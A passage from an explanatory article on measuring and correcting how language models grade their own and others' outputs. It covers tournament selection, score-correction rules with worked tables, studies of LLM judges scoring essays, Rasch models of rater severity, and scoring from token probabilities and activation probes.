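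The tournament format determines how much a single grading error matters. *GenSelect* (2025) notes that comparing every pair takes a lot of computation with models that reason at length, and that knockout tournaments take less but make the user wait longer, since each round has to finish before the next begins. A knockout also eliminates a solution after one loss. If one of 16 solutions is right and the model prefers it to a wrong one 80 percent of the time, its chance of winning all four rounds is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. In a Swiss-system tournament, a solution can lose once and still finish first.

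### The best of a bad batch

None of this helps directly with the most common form of self-grading, in which a model decides whether to accept a single output. A prompt can tell the model to give a 5 only to the best fifth of its work, but the model can't see the rest of that work. When GPT-5-mini graded job applications one at a time, such an instruction barely changed its leniency.

If the model writes several answers, it can rank them, but the ranking doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, makes the reason clear. It gives each answer a strength and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference:

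chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

Answer A beats answer B 73 percent of the time whether their strengths are 2 and 1 or 7 and 6. Any number of comparisons among the same answers would fit both sets of strengths equally well, so they can't be used to tell whether the answers are all excellent or all poor.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. If it makes five independent attempts, all five will be wrong 59 percent of the time. Even a perfect ranking will then put a wrong answer first, and a system that treats first place as a pass will accept it. In the method by Singh and colleagues, a wrong solution could also end with a perfect record if every rival was worse.

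Scores given side by side carry some information about the level, because the model can give both answers a 3, but they are still subject to leniency. Grading in groups of five reduced GPT-5-mini's surplus on the job applications, but almost two thirds of it remained on the scale in words. An answer's score will also depend on the other answers in its group, which is awkward when the pass mark is fixed.

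A developer can therefore compare answers to choose one, then use a separate check, ideally a test, to decide whether to accept it. Where no test exists, the comparison could include an earlier output that people judged just good enough. An answer that beats this output regardless of which the model sees first has met a standard from outside the batch, provided the two tasks are similar enough to compare and the model can recognize what made the earlier output acceptable.

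## Correcting scores after they are given

Rubrics, graded examples and side-by-side grading change how a model arrives at its scores, but a developer can also leave the grading alone and correct the scores afterwards. This requires a reference sample, a set of outputs that each have both a score from the model and a reference score from people or tests. The developer uses the sample to find a rule that converts model scores into reference scores, then applies the rule to new model scores.

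### Four rules for the same six outputs

In the table, *x* is the model's score, *r* is the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores in the sample, and *s* and *t* are their respective standard deviations.

| Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Offset | *x* − (mean score − mean reference score) |
| Straight line | mean reference score + *b* × (*x* − mean score), where *b* = *r* × *t* ÷ *s* |
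| Quantile matching | The reference score that has the same percentile among reference scores as *x* has among the model's scores |
| Isotonic regression | The value at *x* of the curve that never falls and has the smallest sum of squared errors |

Suppose a model scores six of its own outputs 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, and trained raters score the same outputs 2, 5, 3, 5, 6 and 9.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 | Average error |
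|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | – |
| Self-score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Offset | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Straight line | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Quantile matching | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6 | 9 | 0.4 |

The self-scores average 8 and the reference scores average 5, so the offset subtracts 3 from every score. But the model overrated its worst output by 4 points and its best by only 1, so after the correction the worst is still 1 point too high and the best is 2 points too low. A constant offset always leaves errors like these when inflation is larger for bad work. The straight line, which has a slope of 1.5, corrects the scores better because it also spreads them out.

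Quantile matching replaces each self-score with the reference score of the same rank, so the lowest self-score becomes the lowest reference score. Isotonic regression uses the average reference score at each self-score level, but merges neighboring levels when that average would fall as the self-score rises. For example, if one output with a self-score of 7 has a reference score of 5, and two outputs with self-scores of 8 have reference scores averaging 4, isotonic regression gives all three outputs their combined average, 4.3.

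The errors in the last column make the more flexible rules look better than they are, because the errors were measured on the same six outputs used to fit the rules. Isotonic regression, for example, turns every future 10 into a 9 because of one output. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of combined verdicts from several judges, reports that isotonic regression memorized its sample when the scores took few distinct values, as they often do in self-grading.

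The rules also differ in what they do to range restriction. The slope of the straight line includes the correlation, so if *r* is .5, the corrected scores vary only half as much as the reference scores. That is the right amount of caution for someone who wants the smallest squared error. Quantile matching restores the full spread but, like an instruction to use the whole scale, it can spread out the mistakes too. For scores that follow bell curves, the typical errors are:

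straight line: *t* × √(1 − *r*²)

full spread restored: *t* × √(2 − 2*r*)

The second error is larger unless the correlation is perfect. A developer may accept the larger error to get a realistic share of high and low grades, but should not if the goal is the best estimate for each output.

### Outputs that share a score

None of the four rules separates outputs 3 and 4, which both scored 8 although one deserves a 3 and the other a 5. Each rule uses only the score, so it would give both outputs the same correction even with a larger sample or a more flexible curve.

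Correcting scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't change the order of the outputs. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that any pass mark on the corrected scores accepts the same outputs as some pass mark on the original scores. The correction therefore can't improve the AUROC or the trade-off between accepting more outputs and accepting fewer mistakes.

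Shen's experiment is direct evidence about self-grading. Eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions per task. The main one, Platt scaling, is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = *a* × log-odds of stated confidence + *b*

Gemma 3 1B answered only 25.5 percent of the science questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by 69 percentage points on average. Platt scaling cut this error to 3 points. Temperature scaling cut it only to 26 points because it leaves out the constant term *b*, so it cannot move a confidence from above 50 percent to below 50 percent.

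The corrected confidence was accurate on average but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.52 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.51 for Gemma 3 12B, which answered 89 percent of the same questions correctly. A model with that accuracy could do about as well by reporting 89 percent confidence every time. Isotonic regression made the problem slightly worse by merging an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, leaving fewer possible pass marks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found the same pattern in models that interpret another model's internal activity, where correction brought the calibration error close to zero even for self-reports that carried almost no information.

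Tied outputs can only be separated with information other than the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) added response length to the correction, since judges often favour long responses regardless of quality, and the ranking became more accurate.

### Corrections on larger samples

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 corrections on about 62,600 scores that four judges gave to summaries, chatbot replies and other responses. The evidence concerns judges rather than self-grading. A version of quantile matching that updates after every new reference score ranked first overall and reduced the median error on new outputs by 31 percent, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The median rank correlation with human scores was .494 both before and after correction.

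Small samples provided most of the benefit, and giving the methods ten times as much data reduced their average error by only 4.3 percent. The task mattered more than the amount of data. Most methods worked well on four of the five datasets, but none did on the fifth, where every item had its own rubric. A score of 4 can mean something different under each rubric, so one correction rule can't work for every item.

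Scores can still predict individual ratings poorly after their average error is removed. Lyu and Thompson corrected the scores of judges such as Claude Opus 4.7, whose scores for workplace tasks were on average 3.2 points too low on a nine-point scale. The correction removed nearly all of this error, yet the corrected scores explained at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Because only one worker rated each response, even a perfect judge would have explained well under 100 percent of the variation.

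A correction can also create a ceiling effect. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used about 300 expert scores to fit isotonic regressions that corrected three strict judges' scores of medical diagnoses. The corrected averages matched the experts', but the corrected scores covered a narrower range because the correction raised them and could not go above 5.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

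Sunkavalli tested corrections as part of a much wider study of language models as raters. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English ones, usually three times each. Claude Sonnet 4 graded only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access during the study.

On the Portuguese essays, which were marked out of 1,000 points, the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. The other ten judges were also too severe, by 23 to 148 points. The judges' correlations with the human marks were similar and did not reveal these differences.

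Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's scores and tested the correction on 400 others. The last two columns show shares of all essays for Amazon's Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Typical error, all judges | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Quantile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

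With an offset, ten essays were enough to reduce the typical error to 167, and 30 reduced it to 162. Wrongly failed essays fell from 56 to 10 percent, but wrongly passed essays increased, and 26 percent of the decisions were still wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would have produced a typical error of about 180. That is smaller than the uncorrected judges' error and not much larger than the corrected judges' error.

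Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for quantile matching to overfitting, but the error added by restoring the full spread would explain it without overfitting. With a standard deviation of 180 and the judges' average correlation of .515, the two formulas for typical error give 154 for a straight line and 177 for a rule that restores the spread, almost exactly what Sunkavalli measured. If this is the cause, more human-scored essays would not help. Subasic and colleagues measured absolute errors on a five-point scale, which give less weight to a few large misses. This may be one reason quantile matching did better there.

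An offset also assumes that a judge is equally severe on good and bad essays. On the Portuguese essays, judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest. Part of this gap arises because the essays were sorted by the same human marks the judges were compared with. Some essays are in the bottom fifth because a human marked them too harshly, and a second marker would tend to score them higher. Sunkavalli therefore used the English essays, which two trained raters had marked, and sorted them by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other's. Judges were still more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones in two of the four sets, but not in the third, and the pattern reversed in the fourth. Whether an offset is enough therefore has to be checked for each task.

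### Repeated grading, new versions and separate calls

Repeating the grading made the scores steadier but not much more accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached a consistency of .80 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a single call, and the other three needed two calls. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human marks than two trained raters were from each other.

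In Sunkavalli's breakdown of the Portuguese scores, differences in judges' general severity had a variance of 4,048, disagreements about particular essays 3,471, and changes between repeated calls 1,877. Averaging many calls removes only the changes between calls, which are about a fifth of the total. Applying an offset to each judge's scores removes the differences in severity. A judge's consistent disagreement about a particular essay remains after both corrections.

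A correction also stops being valid when the model changes. In this table, a positive number means the newer version gave higher marks to the same Portuguese essays.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

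The two updates in the Sonnet series shifted scores in opposite directions, so past updates don't predict the next one. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' marks fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Correcting each version separately, based on 100 essays, removed the false decline on average, with an error of about 13 points either way. A developer can detect such a change by having both versions grade the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100.

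The remedy for halo is to change how judges grade rather than to correct their scores afterward. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after accounting for the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. When six cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median halo fell from .31 to .16, with reductions in five of the six. It is unclear whether judges show more halo than people do. A first comparison suggested that they might, but when Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher level of the two.

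### A severity for every rater

An offset compares one judge with one set of reference scores. When several raters grade overlapping sets of work, researchers in educational measurement often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of every rater together, on one scale. It predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of *k* rather than the score just below it:

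log(probability of *k* ÷ probability of *k* − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The quality of the output |
| δ | The difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good scores are rare on it |
| α | The severity of the rater |
| τₖ | The difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*, which lets some steps be harder than others |

Suppose an output has a quality of 2, and the criterion and the step from 4 to 5 each have a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of giving a 5 rather than a 4 are 1, so a score that is either a 4 or a 5 will be a 5 about 73 percent of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50 percent.

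A term for grading one's own work would go on the right-hand side, next to severity:

θ − δ − α − τₖ + γ × own

As in the self-bias regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, "own" is 1 only for the rater's own outputs, and each rater has a separate γ. Working in log-odds reduces the distortion from the end of the scale. A γ of 0.5 raises a 50 percent chance of the higher score to 62 percent, but a 95 percent chance to only 97 percent, so under this model the same bias adds few points to a strong author's scores.

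Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The language models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments, so this is evidence about how they judge text written by people. An earlier project had 11,143 people rate 50,070 comments. Sachdeva and Boudol used those ratings to set fixed values for each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty, which let them measure the language models' severity on the same scale as people's. All nine were less severe than the median person, which here means they were more willing to call a comment hateful.

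However, one severity per model was not enough, because 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question needed a significant adjustment. Models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, it nearly halved the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer. Severity also depended on which group a comment attacked, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. The adjustment for the attacked group has the same form as γ, with "comments about this group" in place of "own work".

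The τ terms, which estimate the steps between answers on a scale, can reveal unused parts of the scale that agreement statistics miss. The models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of .76), but the estimated steps were out of order, which suggests that some middle answers were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness.

The Rasch model can't estimate leniency from self-scores alone, because raising every output's quality and the rater's severity by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. To estimate it, other raters have to grade some of the same outputs, and the self-grading model has to grade some outputs it didn't write. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the Rasch model separately to people and to language models. This is useful for comparing raters within each group, but a severity of 0 in one group may not equal a severity of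 0 in the other.

γ is also hard to estimate precisely with few judges. In the story experiment, Chae and colleagues used a related regression with a self-grading term. When they let this term differ between their ten judges, its average stayed the same but became much less certain, and no criterion showed significant self-preference.

The Rasch model may add little when every rater grades every output. The model and plain averages ranked Sunkavalli's judges in the same order of severity. The model is more useful when raters grade different outputs, because it accounts for some raters receiving better work than others.

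### Detail that the written score leaves out

Corrections can't separate two outputs that both scored 8, but the model's token probabilities sometimes can. Instead of keeping only the written number, software can average all the scores on the scale, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it:

expected score = sum of (score × probability of that score)

Suppose the model gives one output a 10 percent chance of a 7, 50 percent of an 8 and 40 percent of a 9. It gives a second output a 10 percent chance of a 6, 40 percent of a 7 and 50 percent of an 8. If it writes the most likely score, both get an 8, but their expected scores are 8.3 and 7.4.

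*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score, using four judges and pairs of responses for which people had chosen a winner. The expected score did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each response alone from 1 to 9, without writing out their reasoning, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2 to 79.3 percent.

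Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of that gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17 percent of pairs, and its expected scores favored the right winner in 72 percent of those. A coin flip would have been right 50 percent of the time, so breaking ties should add .17 × .22, or about 4 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama gives about 7 points.

Written reasoning reduced the benefit of using the expected score. After explaining its view, a judge usually puts most of the probability on one number. With reasoning, the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities fell from .103 to .039 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most of the tests where judges gave scores, the expected score was more accurate without reasoning. The tasks were mostly general requests and the models are old, so this is weak evidence about current models that reason at length.

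*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined expected scores with a 100-point scale. It counted a conflict whenever a judge's separate scores for two responses disagreed with its choice between them when shown both. Conflicts fell from 23.3 to 14.9 percent of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 28.0 to 22.6 percent for GPT-4o. A tie in the scores counts as a conflict if the judge prefers one response, so a method that rarely produces ties will do well on this measure even if it breaks ties poorly. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, with the new scores closer to the reference than ordinary scores in only 45 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the scale. The published formula for converting back to a five-point scale also omits a constant, so a 100 becomes about 4 instead of 5. This doesn't change the order of the scores, but it would matter for a pass mark.

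### Reading the score from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the quality of a response from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A linear probe takes the activations just before the model writes its score, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with three other ways of scoring a response. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the better of two responses, averaged over ten benchmarks.

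| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

"Probability of 'yes'" is the probability the model gives to the word "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between written scores at random.

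The expected score was the best method for three judges but reduced Qwen3's accuracy by 10 points. It failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, which did not follow the new prompt. The probe worked for every judge the researchers tried it on. This suggests that the activations contained information about quality that the output probabilities did not show.

Probes were less suited to estimating absolute quality. On benchmarks with ratings from 1 to 5, scores from Phi-4's probe correlated at about .46 with the reference, compared with .59 for both the written and the expected score. The training method tends to push a probe's scores towards the extremes. Isotonic regression might correct some of this distortion, since the order of the scores is useful even where the spacing between them is wrong.

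| Method | Access to the model | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | Text | None |
| Average of repeated scores | Text, with more calls | None |
| Expected score or probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | None |
| Probe | Internal activations | Pairs of better and worse responses |

Shen notes that deployed systems often don't provide token probabilities. Reading a model's activations normally requires a copy of its weights, so outside users of a closed model can't use probes.

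None of these methods removes leniency, so a developer still needs a reference sample to correct the overall level of the scores. The methods also do not avoid the effects of asking a model about itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that an answer's place in the conversation also changed the token probabilities they measured. Girrbach and colleagues trained some of their probes on responses from strong and weak models. A probe for self-grading would need examples of the model's own successes and failures, because the differences between a strong and a weak model's responses may not resemble those between one model's good and bad responses.

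### A reference sample of the model's own work

An offset based on a model's grades of other authors' work removes its general leniency but not its bias toward its own outputs. The remaining error could be larger for bad work, since the model may overlook mistakes in its own outputs that it would notice in someone else's.

The model must also grade the sample in the format that the finished system uses. The code test by Khullar and colleagues showed that the format affects how lenient the model is towards failing work. Suppose that patches scored 8 in a fresh context pass their tests nine times in ten, but patches scored 8 in the original conversation pass six times in ten. A correction based on the fresh-context scores will overestimate how often patches graded in the original conversation pass. If the system grades revised drafts, or only the one selected from several attempts, the sample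 should consist of the same kind of work.

What a score means also depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose again that a model gives its top score to 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. If 70 percent of its answers are right, an answer with the top score has an 82 percent chance of being right. On harder tasks, where 30 percent are right, that chance is only 46 percent.

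Shen's results show that a correction can work poorly across different models and tasks. A single temperature correction for all models and tasks left an average calibration error of 16 points, and a separate one for each task did no better. A separate one for each combination of model and task reduced the error to 7 points. Shen also chose confidence thresholds that kept errors below 20 percent on science questions, then used them on questions about common misconceptions. All five models tested this way exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

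The size of the sample depends on what the developer wants to know. If the errors in individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a sample of 30 outputs is enough to estimate the average surplus to within about half a point, and 100 outputs are enough to estimate it to within 0.3. Showing that high scores are safe takes a larger sample, because only the high-scoring outputs count. Shen used 200 questions for each task and could guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below 20 percent among the accepted answers for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task. Shen could not guarantee a rate below 10 percent for any of them.
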